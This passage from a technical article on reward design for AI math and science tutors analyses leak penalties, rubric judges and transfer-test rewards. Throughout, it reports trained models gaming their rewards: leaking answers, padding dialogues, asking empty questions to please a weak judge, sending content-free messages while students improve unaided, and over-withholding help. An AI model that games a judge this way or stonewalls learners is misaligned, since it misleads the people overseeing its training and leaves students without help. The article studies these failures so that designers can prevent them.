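| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
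| Hard version, λ = 1.0, with hidden reasoning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| Trained without the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to leak the answer in almost every dialogue. With the penalty at λ = 1.5, leakage was down to 5.4%, but the gain was 15 points lower. Neither measure fell steadily between these settings. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 leaked more than the one trained with 0.75, and the gain rose again at 1.25.

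With 500 test problems, luck in the choice of problems would rarely produce a gap as large as that between 10.6% and 18.4%. But results probably also vary between training runs with the same setting, and the table has only one result for each. Each run cost about $400 in computing time, so a designer could afford to repeat each setting before choosing between neighbouring values of λ.

The tutors trained at 1.25 and 1.5 hadn't stopped helping, even though these penalties are at or above the break-even in the invented example. The real judge may have made fewer errors than the invented one. The way GRPO compares dialogues could also have kept them helping. If the judge accepts all eight dialogues about a problem, none is penalised, and their rewards differ only by solve rate (apart from small bonuses like the one for ending early), so training favours the dialogues that helped the student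 most. If rejections were independent, a tutor with a 2% rejection rate would have all eight dialogues accepted in about 85% of groups.

A tutor that has learned to withhold help can learn to give it again, provided that some of its dialogues still help more than others and the judge accepts the more helpful ones. The break-even calculation only compares the average rewards of two fixed tutors, so it can't predict how training will change a tutor.

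### Training without the solve rate

In one run, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate from the reward, so the tutor earned its main reward by avoiding rejection. Training raised the tutor's teaching score from −0.2 to 3.9, but it then improved the student's solve rate by only 7.6 points, compared with 11.3 before training. A designer who tracked only leakage and the teaching score would have seen both improve and missed the smaller gain in solve rate.

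The drop in the gain alone isn't enough to conclude that the tutor learned to withhold too much. The student could see the dialogue during the retest and copy a leaked answer, and the model leaked answers far more often before training.

By a rough calculation, leaked answers could account for nearly all of the gain from the tutor trained with λ = 0. The tutor model could solve about 66% of the problems before training, and the student about 25%. If the tutor always announced its answer and the student always copied it, the solve rate would rise by about 41 points. The tutor trained with λ = 0 leaked in 89.5% of dialogues, which on this basis would produce a gain of about 37 points, close to the actual gain of 36.2.

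For the model before training, the same calculation gives 12 points from leaks, more than its entire gain of 11.3. For the tutor trained without the solve rate, leaks would contribute only 1.4 of the 7.6 points. That tutor may have given more legitimate help than the original model, even though its student solved fewer problems.

It is more informative to compare the tutor trained without the solve rate with the two hard-version tutors, which leaked almost as rarely but had the solve rate in their reward. Their gains were 12.6 and 20.5 points. The table doesn't show which of them is the exact counterpart, but removing the solve rate seems to have reduced the gain by between 5 and 13 points, and the difference in leakage would explain only about 1 point of that. This is some evidence, though from single training runs, that a reward based only on the judge's approval produces a less helpful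 tutor. The tutor might have stonewalled, given confusing hints or ended conversations too soon.

If we subtract the estimated contribution of leaks here too, the tutors trained with penalties (λ) from 0.5 to 1.5 have gains of 17 to 23 points, with no clear trend. So most of the apparent drop in gains at higher penalties may just be due to students copying fewer answers.

These estimates assume that every leak is equally useful and that training didn't change how many problems the tutor could solve. The leakage figures also depend heavily on the test. When Macina and colleagues retested one of these tutors in 2026 with a different judge and set-up, it gave away the answer in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from.

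### LearnLM's low gains

The two versions of LearnLM had the highest teaching scores in the comparison and the smallest gains in the student's solve rate. LearnLM 1.5 Pro scored 5.9 for teaching and leaked the answer in only 2.6% of dialogues, but raised the solve rate by just 1.5 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conjecture about excessive leak penalties only for LearnLM 2.0, which they think is less effective when students need more direct guidance.

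Low leakage alone doesn't explain these gains, since the tutor trained with λ = 1.5 leaked the answer in only 5.4% of dialogues and still achieved a gain of 21.2 points. But unlike LearnLM, that tutor had trained on the same kind of problem with the same simulated student. It had also practised finishing within 16 turns. LearnLM may have given good hints that this student couldn't use, or needed more turns to get through a problem. The results are consistent with over-withholding but don't establish it.

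All these results also come from models available in 2025 and one simulated student. Macina and colleagues found that two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave away the answer in only 5% to 7% of dialogues and still produced large gains on the tutored problem.

### Choosing a penalty, or replacing it

A designer can estimate the break-even penalty before training by prompting one tutor to help generously, another to ask only empty questions and a third to give away answers, then running all three through the student model and the judge. Their solve rates and rejection rates give the range of penalties that favours the helpful tutor. If that range is narrow or empty, the judge needs fixing before the designer tunes λ. Repeating the check during training is worthwhile because a change in how the tutor writes can change how often the judge rejects it.

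*PEARL* avoids a single penalty by comparing the scores within each group of dialogues separately for each of its eight criteria, then averaging the results. This stops one criterion from dominating just because its scores vary more. With training, the tutor's scores rose from 41.1 to 76.5 for leakage control, from 92.2 to 94.7 for completeness and from 60.9 to 73.5 for adaptive teaching. Another model gave these ratings, so they don't show how much students learned. *PEARL* also reduces the reward for dialogues that take more turns than the shortest completed one in the group, which discourages endless questions but could also discourage patient help.

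The reward can also penalise too little help directly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, divide help into five levels:

0. an open question with no substantive hint
1. a general direction
2. the relevant concept
3. a specific instruction for the next step
4. a complete solution to a similar problem

At each turn, a separate model writes a hint at every level, and the researchers measure how likely the student model is to respond correctly after each one. The target level is one below that of the most effective hint. The tutor receives a positive reward for helping at the target level and a penalty proportional to how far its help is above or below that level.

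Suppose the bracket student responds best to level 3, an instruction to multiply both terms by 3. The target is then level 2, a reminder that the number outside applies to the whole bracket. Asking "What do you think comes next?" is two levels too low, so it receives the same penalty as showing a full solution to a similar problem, which is two levels too high.

This reward could still favour some over-withholding. If a beginner responds best to a complete worked example, the tutor gets a higher reward for giving a next-step instruction, even if the beginner cannot follow it.

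## Writing rubrics that do not reward questions for their own sake

The *UCO* reward compares a tutor's help with a target level, which means generating and testing several hints at every turn. Many designers instead write a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it, which takes less computation. This goes wrong when the rubric describes what good tutoring looks like, because a tutor can fit that description without helping the student. For example, good tutors ask a lot of questions, but the judge can recognise a question much more easily than it can tell whether the question helped.

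### Scoring the five replies

A rubric might have four items, each worth one point: the reply doesn't give the answer, asks a question, is encouraging, and is on topic. All four sound reasonable, but they concern the surface of the reply. The table shows marks for the five replies to the student who wrote 3x − 2 = 12, first on these items and then with two items about content added. The marks are invented, but a real judge could easily give them.

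| Reply | No answer | Question | Encouraging | On topic | Surface total | Addresses her error | Usable for the next step | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't give answers." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "What do you think comes next?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "Look carefully at your work." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "What does the 3 multiply inside the bracket?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
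| "x = 6." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"What do you think" invites the student's opinion, and a judge might find that encouraging. If so, the stock question gets full marks on the surface items and beats the targeted one. A stricter judge would withhold the point for encouragement, and the two questions would tie. Either way, the tutor gains nothing by working out what the student did wrong.

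The content items reverse the order, but they put the targeted question ahead by only one point. A false leak flag would erase that lead, leaving the questions tied at 4 if the flag removes only the "no answer" point. The targeted question is also more likely to be falsely flagged, because it points at the step the student has to fix.

Many rewards penalise leaks more harshly than that. Suppose a flag sets the whole score to zero, and the judge wrongly flags the targeted question with probability p but never flags the stock question. The targeted question then averages 5(1 − p) and the stock question 4, so the stock question scores higher once p exceeds 20%. Doubling the weight of the two content items raises that threshold to 43%. Deleting the items for questions and encouragement instead raises it to 50%, because the targeted question then scores 4 when it isn't flagged and the stock question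 scores only 2. Removing surface items can therefore protect good hints at least as well as giving the content items more weight.

The judge also needs to see the whole conversation. If the student answers "the x" and the tutor repeats the targeted question word for word, a judge that sees only the latest reply will award another 5.

### A reward made of surface cues

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, built a reward largely from features like these. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to discuss science with Chinese primary-school children, first by imitation of 797 example dialogues and then with GRPO. They call the approach "heuristic reinforcement learning". Each of the tutor's replies earns

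reward = α × cognitive lift + β × engagement − γ × directness

In the full version, α and β are 0.4 and γ is 0.2.

To measure cognitive lift, a judge rates the student's message and the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental demand from 1 (remembering) to 6 (creating). The lift is the reply's level minus the message's level, divided by 5. This rewards the tutor for making the conversation more demanding, which may be wrong for a student who is stuck. If a judge put "I got 3x − 2 = 12 and now I'm stuck" at level 3, the targeted question about the bracket might be level 2, for a lift of −0.2. "Can you invent another equation with the same solution?" would be level 6 and score +0.6, although the student couldn't answer it. AutoTutor's sequence from pump to prompt generally becomes less demanding with each move, so a tutor following it would tend to lose reward as it gave more help.

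The engagement score comes from a classifier that detects rhetorical questions, analogies, superlatives and similar extremes, and openings that invite a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues chose these cues because they correlated with children sending a follow-up message in the logs of a real platform. But a child may write again because she is curious or because the reply confused her.

Directness penalises the tutor for introducing key terms. For each science question, the researchers list words that the child should discover for herself, such as "photosynthesis", and the penalty is the share of those words that the tutor introduces. Words in the child's preceding message are exempt, so a tutor does not lose reward for saying "chlorophyll" to a child who has just asked about it. However, the tutor can still be penalised for a word that the child used two messages earlier. It can also avoid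 the penalty while explaining the entire answer in everyday language.

The weights favour demanding questions. Raising a reply by one Bloom level adds 0.08 to the reward, while introducing one of four listed words subtracts 0.05.

None of the three reward terms measures the child's progress. Her latest message sets the level the tutor must exceed, and nothing she writes afterwards affects the reward for that reply. Only the final test measures progress. In it, a language model plays the child for up to four rounds on each of 30 new questions, and a dialogue succeeds if the child expresses the target idea and the tutor never says a listed word.

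Wang and colleagues report the rates of success and leakage. A dialogue with a leak cannot count as a success, so subtracting the number of successes and the number of dialogues with leaks from 30 gives the number in which the tutor avoided the listed words but the child still didn't reach the idea.

| Tutor | Success | Leak | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model with a Socratic prompt | 9 | 9 | 12 |
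| After imitating example dialogues | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| After GRPO with the full reward | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| After GRPO without the directness penalty | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Larger model, prompted to avoid listed terms | 12 | 2 | 16 |

A designer should look for over-withholding in the last column. The larger model with explicit restrictions on its vocabulary leaked least, but it also had the most children who did not reach the idea. That is consistent with over-withholding, though some of those dialogues may have contained good hints and run out of rounds.

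The best trained tutor's results are more encouraging than its reward formula would lead us to expect. GRPO without the directness penalty increased successes from 15 to 19 and left the last column unchanged, so these results show no sign that rewarding surface cues produced stonewalling. The imitation stage may have helped by giving the model useful questions to build on. When asked why plants need sunlight, the trained tutor has the child imagine a plant left in the dark for a week, which gives her something to reason from.

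Dropping the directness penalty appeared to raise success and reduce leakage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary generally, including words the tutor needed for its hints. That could explain the lower success with the penalty, but it is harder to see why penalising leaks would produce more of them. The differences are six successes and three leaks, which could be due to chance. A small search over the weights adds to the doubt. Every trial with γ of at least 0.2 and β of at most 0.4 scored below zero on the researchers' combined measure, yet their main run, with γ at 0.2 and β at 0.4, scored 0.317.

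### Giving the judge the student's state

*PEARL* gives its judge much more information by having it consider the simulated student's state together with the problem, the reference solution and the whole dialogue. The student has a profile of traits such as perseverance and attention, and a record of which pieces of knowledge she has mastered. Some pieces depend on others, and the record changes as the tutor teaches.

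For the bracket student, that record would show whether she can multiply out a bracket. If she still can't after three attempts, the judge has grounds to accept a direct explanation such as "The 3 multiplies both terms, so the left side is 3x − 6." Under the definition of leakage, revealing an answer prematurely is a leak, but direct explanation may be appropriate once a student has made sufficient attempts, remains stuck or asks for an explanation. The criterion for adaptive teaching is whether the tutor changes strategy when the student is stuck, so a tutor that repeats stock questions would fail it.

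The judge can apply these provisions only when students get stuck. In a test of the simulator on 500 problems, 65.7% of the student's turns contained a correct attempt, 25.3% a partly correct one, and 4.5% an incorrect one. The remaining 4.5% contained no attempt. If training was similar, the tutor would have had little practice with students who fail repeatedly.

The developers added the parts of their method one at a time and scored the resulting tutors out of 100.

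| Version of the tutor | Socratic guidance | Adaptive teaching | Completeness | Leakage control | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 75.9 | 6.8 |
| With rubric rewards | 91.2 | 90.5 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 16.7 |
| With criteria balanced and scores rounded | 93.3 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 84.7 | 15.0 |
| With a penalty for extra turns | 88.6 | 90.7 | 96.1 | 89.3 | 6.9 |

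Training on the rubric made dialogues more than twice as long, in a test that allowed at most 20 turns. The high completeness scores suggest that students usually reached the end, so the tutor seems to have been padding the dialogues more than blocking progress. The turn penalty then cut their length by more than half while completeness rose slightly, so the extra turns evidently weren't needed to finish the problems.

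Scores for guidance and adaptive teaching fell when the dialogues became shorter. The longer dialogues may have contained more useful help, or the judge may have given higher marks to dialogues with more questions. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because they come from the same reward model that trained the tutor, and the comparison has no separate measure of learning. An outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that the finished tutor improved on the original model by 4.2 points in guidance, compared with 9.5 according to the reward model. Gemini found a larger improvement than the reward model did in adaptive teaching, but it did not score the intermediate versions.

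The turn penalty itself is tiny. *PEARL* rounds each criterion's score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and extra turns can reduce only the part above the lower edge of that band. The reduction is 2% of that part for each extra turn, compounded. A dialogue with a score of 0.9 that runs ten turns longer than the shortest completed one drops to

0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.882

It can never fall below a dialogue in the 0.7 band, however long it is.

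A reduction of 0.018 could still halve the length because of how the training algorithm rescales rewards. If four dialogues in a group score 0.9 and four score 0.882, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those scores into advantages of about +1 and −1. When all the dialogues are equally good on a criterion, only length separates their scores, and it has a full-sized effect on that criterion's advantage. All the dialogues in a group begin with the same problem and student state, so a tutor isn't penalised because a slow student took longer than a quick one. But only the other criteria discourage it from hurrying a slow student.

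In a blind comparison of dialogues, teachers preferred the finished tutor in 64.1% of cases and the original model in 31.2%. This result supports the method as a whole, but it does not show whether any single part of it helped.

### Scoring the tutor's plans

A judge can also read the reasoning that some models write before they reply, which the student never sees. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, kept the reward formula of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with λ at 0.75, and added a term for this hidden reasoning:

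(thinking score − 0.6) × 0.3

The thinking score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the reasoning considers the student's understanding and plans a suitable response. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.12, almost as much as one more correct answer in the simulated student's eight attempts (0.125).

A tutor could therefore reason that the student has forgotten to multiply the 2, plan to draw her attention to it, then write "What do you think comes next?" and still earn credit for the plan. Lee and colleagues don't report this happening, and rewarding the solve rate gives their tutor an incentive to carry out its plans. The thinking score had a small benefit. It raised the solve-rate gain from 28.1 to 28.4 percentage points with ordinary instructions, and from 27.5 to 29.4 with instructions based on the mathematician George Pólya's problem-solving method. With the Pólya instructions, leakage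 also fell from 21.4% to 17.2% of replies.

Their results also show that a judge's helpfulness ratings can differ widely from how much a tutor helps the student. GPT-5.2 with the Pólya instructions raised the student's solve rate by 34 points without leaking, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated only 44% of its replies helpful. The best of the trained tutors raised the solve rate by 29.4 points and had 77.6% of its replies rated helpful. GPT-4o-mini had also judged helpfulness during that tutor's training, so the tutor had learned to write replies that this judge rates highly. A reward based only on those ratings would have given a tutor no incentive to produce the larger gain.

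### Learning from pairs of replies

Instead of writing out criteria for a judge, a designer can train a model on examples of better and worse replies. Ped-RM, the source of the teaching scores in the comparison of leak penalties, works this way. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained it from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a problem, the conversation so far and one reply, and outputs a number. For each training pair, the loss is

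loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply − m)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is an optional margin. With m at zero, the loss is 0.13 if the preferred reply is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind, so training pushes the preferred reply's score up relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and twice the score doesn't mean twice the teaching quality.

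About 3,600 of the preference pairs come from *MathDial*, a collection of conversations between human teachers and simulated students. The preferred reply is something a teacher wrote early in the conversation to probe the student's thinking or focus her attention, and the rejected reply consists of steps from the reference solution. A model could get many of these pairs right just by preferring questions to statements. These pairs also include no case where telling the student a step is the better choice.

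Another 4,500 pairs come from *MRBench*, where people marked replies against eight criteria. The preferred reply in each pair is the one that meets more of them. The criteria include whether a reply locates the mistake and whether it gives the student something to act on, so a model can learn from these pairs to tell a targeted question from a stock one. But all criteria count equally, so a reply that gives the student nothing to act on can still be preferred if it has a better tone and sounds more human.

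Macina and colleagues tested the model on 482 pairs of replies, each made up of a novice teacher's reply and an expert's rewrite of it. The model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Novices in this data often gave away the answer where experts offered hints or questions, so the test mainly checks whether the model can distinguish replies that give away the answer from those that offer hints or questions.

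One of their printed examples shows what it can miss. A student has to find the cost of croissants for sandwiches for 24 people, who each eat two, when 12 croissants cost $8. She correctly calculates that they need 48 sandwiches, but wrongly assumes that each sandwich takes two croissants and gets $64 instead of $32. These are some of the scores.

| Reply (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks how many croissants each sandwich needs | 7.66 |
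| Asks why she multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Asks how many sandwiches Margaret needs | 4.59 |
| Works out the 48 sandwiches for her | −0.36 |
| Tells her that four dozen will cost 8 × 4 | −1.91 |
| Praises her solution as correct | −4.25 |

The model is good at penalising false praise, and it scores both replies that do part of the work lower than the questions. But it scores a question about a step the student got right almost as highly as one about her mistake. The printed commentary describes both questions as aimed at the exact error. A tutor trained on this score would gain very little by finding the step with the mistake.

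Ped-RM gives encouragement alone a low score. Among novice teachers' replies, "That was a good try" scores in the bottom quarter, while a reply that praises the student's effort and then asks "What is the dividend?" scores in the top quarter. So a completely empty reply would probably score badly, but an irrelevant question with a friendly opening might score well.

Ped-RM also seems a poor guide to whole conversations. In *PEARL*, two experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of complete dialogues. Ped-RM matched the teachers' choices on 50.7% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, while *PEARL*'s own reward model matched them on 82.0% and GPT-5.1 on 78.3%. Ped-RM was designed to score single replies, so the result doesn't undermine its use for that, but a designer shouldn't expect it to detect a tutor that asks good-looking questions for ten turns without making progress.

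### Gaming that researchers have seen

The clearest report of a model learning to ask pointless questions comes from outside tutoring. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. A judge model of the same size scored each prediction on how closely its meaning matched the real reply and how much of the real reply's information it contained.

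The judge's scores rose throughout training while the predictions got worse. In blind comparisons on 100 conversations, two human annotators never preferred the trained models' replies to the real ones. The models had learned to write at length, repeat earlier lines, reaffirm details unnecessarily and ask superfluous clarifying questions. The judge's criteria didn't mention questions, but asking them may have raised scores because a weak judge rated longer, more accommodating replies as more complete.

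Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, which led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the researchers didn't train against it, so it may have its own weaknesses. They also don't report how common the superfluous questions were. Their finding makes it plausible that a tutor would learn to ask empty questions to get higher scores from a small judge, but it doesn't show that any tutor has done so.

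In early runs, the medical tutor *ClinTutor-R1* revealed diagnoses too soon and agreed too readily with dangerous inferences. The developers' solution may have overcorrected. One item in the final rubric rewards guidance that is an open-ended, thought-provoking question to the whole group "rather than a statement or answer", so a plain explanation would lose marks even if the students had exhausted their own ideas. A veto replaces the whole reward with −15 if the tutor makes a medical error, gives unsafe guidance or breaks the required format, but it does not apply to unhelpful guidance.

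Even so, the finished tutor doesn't appear to withhold help. In 300 simulated cases, the researchers planted a mistake in one student's reasoning, and that student acknowledged and corrected it in the next turn 88.5% of the time. The rubric also rewards the tutor for writing an accurate analysis of each student before it speaks, which may have helped. Simulated students may be easier to correct than real ones, but a tutor that asked only stock questions would be unlikely to do so well. A rubric can apparently favour questions and still allow useful teaching if something else in the training leads the tutor to address the student's mistakes.

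### Drafting rules

1. Don't give points for asking a question. In the bracket example, the stock question beat the targeted one on surface items alone. An item such as "Does the reply tell or ask the student something that helps her find her own mistake?" lets a good question score well and gives an empty one nothing.

2. Tell the judge where the mistake is. Ped-RM hardly distinguished a question about the croissant error from one about a correct step. A reference solution and a note of the first wrong line would make that distinction much easier.

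3. Match the difficulty of a question to what the student can do next. The reward in *Beyond Direct Answering* pays for greater mental demand, so a tutor can lose reward for breaking a problem into a smaller step.

4. Define a leak by how much work remains for the student and how often she has tried. A list of forbidden words will miss an answer in plain language and may catch a legitimate hint. The leakage criterion in *PEARL* is a better model, because it permits an explanation once the student has made a real effort.

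5. Include an item that a tutor fails if it repeats a kind of help that has just failed. The judge needs the whole dialogue for this, and the training students need to get stuck often enough for the item to matter.

6. Treat warmth as a minimum standard. Extra praise shouldn't earn extra points or make up for an uncorrected mistake, given how the early versions of *ClinTutor-R1* softened their corrections when friendliness paid.

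7. Use length only to choose between dialogues of similar quality with the same student. The turn penalty in *PEARL* removed about eight rounds this way, but the lower scores for guidance and adaptive teaching are a reason to read some of the shortened dialogues with slow students.

8. If the rubric scores hidden reasoning, check that the reply carries out the plan. Lee and colleagues score the two separately, so a sensible diagnosis can earn credit even when the student receives none of it.

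9. Before training, give the judge some replies written to fool it, such as a stock question with praise in front or a clarifying question whose answer is already in the conversation. During training, have a stronger judge rescore a sample. Gandhi and colleagues saw their small judge's scores climb while people found the replies worse, and a widening gap between two judges would be an early warning of the same thing.

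## Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

A rubric scores what the tutor writes, so even a good one doesn't measure whether the student learned anything. Some researchers therefore base the reward on what the student does next. Whether this discourages over-withholding depends on when they measure the student's performance and what she can see at the time.

### Rewarding the next answer

The quickest thing to measure is the student's very next reply. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a set of maths dialogues and scored each reply:

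score = w × predicted chance of a correct answer + (1 − w) × rubric score

One model predicted whether the student would answer correctly after the tutor's reply, and GPT-4o scored the reply against a teaching rubric. The researchers gave the two scores equal weight (w = 0.5) and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

In one of their examples, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student counted the whole $60 from each dozen as profit. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost money and told the student to try again, which gave a predicted chance of 0.33 that the student's next answer would be correct. The trained tutor first asked for the cost of half a dozen, which gave a predicted chance of 0.84. This reward works against over-withholding because a student who gets no usable help will probably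 answer the next question wrongly.

It can also push a tutor to help too much. The trained tutor ended its reply by asking for $50 divided by 2, which left the student only one line of arithmetic, and GPT-4o still gave the reply 10 out of 10. Scarlatos and colleagues say that most of the tutor's tasks demanded more than this. But a tutor can usually make a correct answer more likely by asking something easier.

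On average, the predicted chance was 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. It is unclear whether these predictions would hold for real students. GPT-3.5 played the students in the dialogues. When two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to produce a correct answer, their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

### EDUARDO's reward, step by step

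In their work on the assistance dilemma, Macina and colleagues measure the student's performance later, on a different problem. Their training recipe, EDUARDO, pairs each tutored problem with a variant that has the same solution structure but new numbers or a new story. In one pair, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1, which is 8. In the variant, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. A student who saw how to substitute from the equation in the first problem can use that method on the variant, where remembering the 8 doesn't help.

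For the student who turned 3(x − 2) = 12 into 3x − 2 = 12, the variant could be 4(x − 3) = 20. The example below uses invented solve rates to show how the reward would work.

1. **Pre-test.** Before any tutoring, the student model attempts 4(x − 3) = 20 sixteen times. It gets four right, a solve rate of 0.25.
2. **Dialogue.** The tutor and student discuss 3(x − 2) = 12 for up to 11 tutor messages. The tutor sees neither the variant nor a reference answer.
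3. **Transfer test.** The student attempts 4(x − 3) = 20 another sixteen times. It can see the conversation, but "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. It gets ten right, or 0.625.
4. **Normalized gain.** The improvement, divided by the largest improvement possible, is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. If the student does worse than before, the gain is the plain difference, which is negative.
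5. **Gates.** An LLM judge checks that the tutor taught correctly and didn't hand over the solution. If the dialogue fails either check, the reward is −0.2, whatever the gain.

The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in the work of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Nobody instructs it to act confused, so its mistakes are real. It takes the pre-test before the dialogue, so the tutor can't increase its reward by confusing the student first.

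EDUARDO also reduces a positive gain if the tutor's messages are long. The budget is 150 tokens per message, a little over 100 words. If a tutor sends nine messages of 50 tokens and one worked example of 300 tokens, the worked example reduces the gain by a fifth under the published formula. A designer who wants the tutor to finish its hint ladder with a full explanation may need a larger budget.

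### Why telling is worthless but not costly

Under the 2025 reward, if a tutor wrote "x = 6", the student could read that answer during the retest. Under EDUARDO, giving the answer adds nothing to the gain, because the student can't see the tutor's message during the test and the new problem has a different answer (8).

But giving the answer doesn't lower the score either. The student's own working stays visible, and it is just as useful for the new problem if the tutor later gives the answer to the old one. Training reduces behaviour that makes a dialogue score worse than others about the same problem, so it doesn't discourage a tutor that already tends to give answers if doing so leaves its score unchanged.

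Macina and colleagues tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model with the full recipe, then again with one part removed each time. They scored the teaching with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward.

| Version | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with leakage | Teaching score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
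| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |
| Testing on the tutored problem instead | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |

Removing the gates roughly doubled leakage and barely changed the gain. The 13% in the third row is hard to interpret, because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

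The experiment provides much less evidence about over-withholding than about telling, because the gain is a poor measure of how much a tutor helped. Before training, the 4B model sent empty messages in 70% of its turns, and its student still gained 0.10. The student model evidently learns a fair amount from its own attempts. The tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues that gave away the answer in 83% of dialogues in this experiment had a gain of 0.13, and the best tutor in the comparison, EDUARDO's 27-billion-parameter version, reached only 0.29.

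### What the gates catch

A dialogue fails the handover gate if the tutor states the final answer before the student has reached it, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out so much of the solution that only arithmetic remains. It fails even if the tutor phrases these hints as questions. The tutor may name a method after the student has made an attempt, and may demonstrate it on a different example at any time.

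These rules let the tutor help the bracket student. She has already written 3x − 2 = 12, so the tutor can ask what the 3 multiplies, and later tell her that it multiplies both terms. A student who writes only "how do I do this?" has a harder time, because her message doesn't count as an attempt under the tutor's instructions. The tutor can show her another example, but a cautious tutor might keep asking her to try.

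Besides checking for mathematical errors, the correctness gate fails a dialogue if the tutor never engages with the problem, repeats phrases across three or more turns, or ends without either pointing out a student's mistake or getting her to correct it. A tutor would therefore fail if it stayed silent or asked "What do you think comes next?" eight times.

Vague hints can still pass the judge, because its instructions exclude hint strength and pacing. A tutor could write "There's a mistake in your second line" and spend the rest of the dialogue asking the student in different words to find it. It would still have pointed out the mistake, engaged with the problem and revealed none of the solution.

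The developers had seen tutors exploit this kind of gap. In a note on reward hacking, Macina and colleagues report "plateaus of no activity", in which the tutor sent content-free messages and was rewarded for the gain that the student made unaided. This comes closer to directly showing a tutor being rewarded for withholding than anything in the medical or rubric-based work. But they mention it only in passing, without counts or a comparison between rewards, so the note doesn't show how often this happens or which part of the reward encourages it.

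They also saw tutors tell the student the answer and ask her to repeat it. Hiding the tutor's words doesn't prevent this, because the student's repetition stays visible. The correctness gate now forbids the trick.

### When withholding could still earn more

As with the 2025 reward, withholding can still pay if the judge wrongly rejects enough good dialogues. Suppose the helpful tutor produces a gain of 0.25 when its dialogues pass, and the withholding tutor always passes. Their average rewards are equal when

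false rejection rate = (0.25 − withholding tutor's gain) ÷ (0.25 + size of penalty)

Above that rate, withholding earns more. The table compares EDUARDO's penalty of 0.2 with a larger one of 1. The figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they leave out the deduction for long messages.

| Withholding tutor | Limit with a penalty of 0.2 | Limit with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student gains nothing | 56% | 20% |
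| Student gains 0.13 unaided | 27% | 10% |
| Student gains 0.13 unaided, and the gates reject 30% of dialogues | 49% | 37% |

The second row is the more realistic starting point, given how much the student gained from tutors that taught it little. With a penalty of 1, withholding would be the better policy if the judge wrongly rejected slightly more than one good dialogue in ten. EDUARDO can use a small penalty because telling no longer raises the gain, so even a small deduction means that telling lowers the reward. A designer who adopts the transfer test but keeps a large penalty from an older reward loses that advantage.

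The last row shows why it helps to reject dialogues with no real teaching. If the gates reject 30% of them, the judge can make many more mistakes about good dialogues before the reward favours withholding.

EDUARDO also decides each gate by a majority of three votes, which is less strict than requiring four approvals. At the 8.5% error rate in the earlier example, three independent votes would wrongly reject only 2% of good dialogues. However, votes from a single model are unlikely to be independent.

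Like the break-even penalty, these limits compare fixed tutors and don't predict what training will produce. If the judge in training rejected as many dialogues for leakage as the test did, the trained 4B tutor would have earned about 0.11 per dialogue (0.69 × 0.25 − 0.31 × 0.2). A withholding tutor that always passes could earn slightly more, 0.13, yet only 3.7% of the trained tutor's messages were empty. Training may never have produced a form of withholding that passed reliably, or the comparison within each group of dialogues may have kept the tutor helping.

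### A tutor that asks more questions

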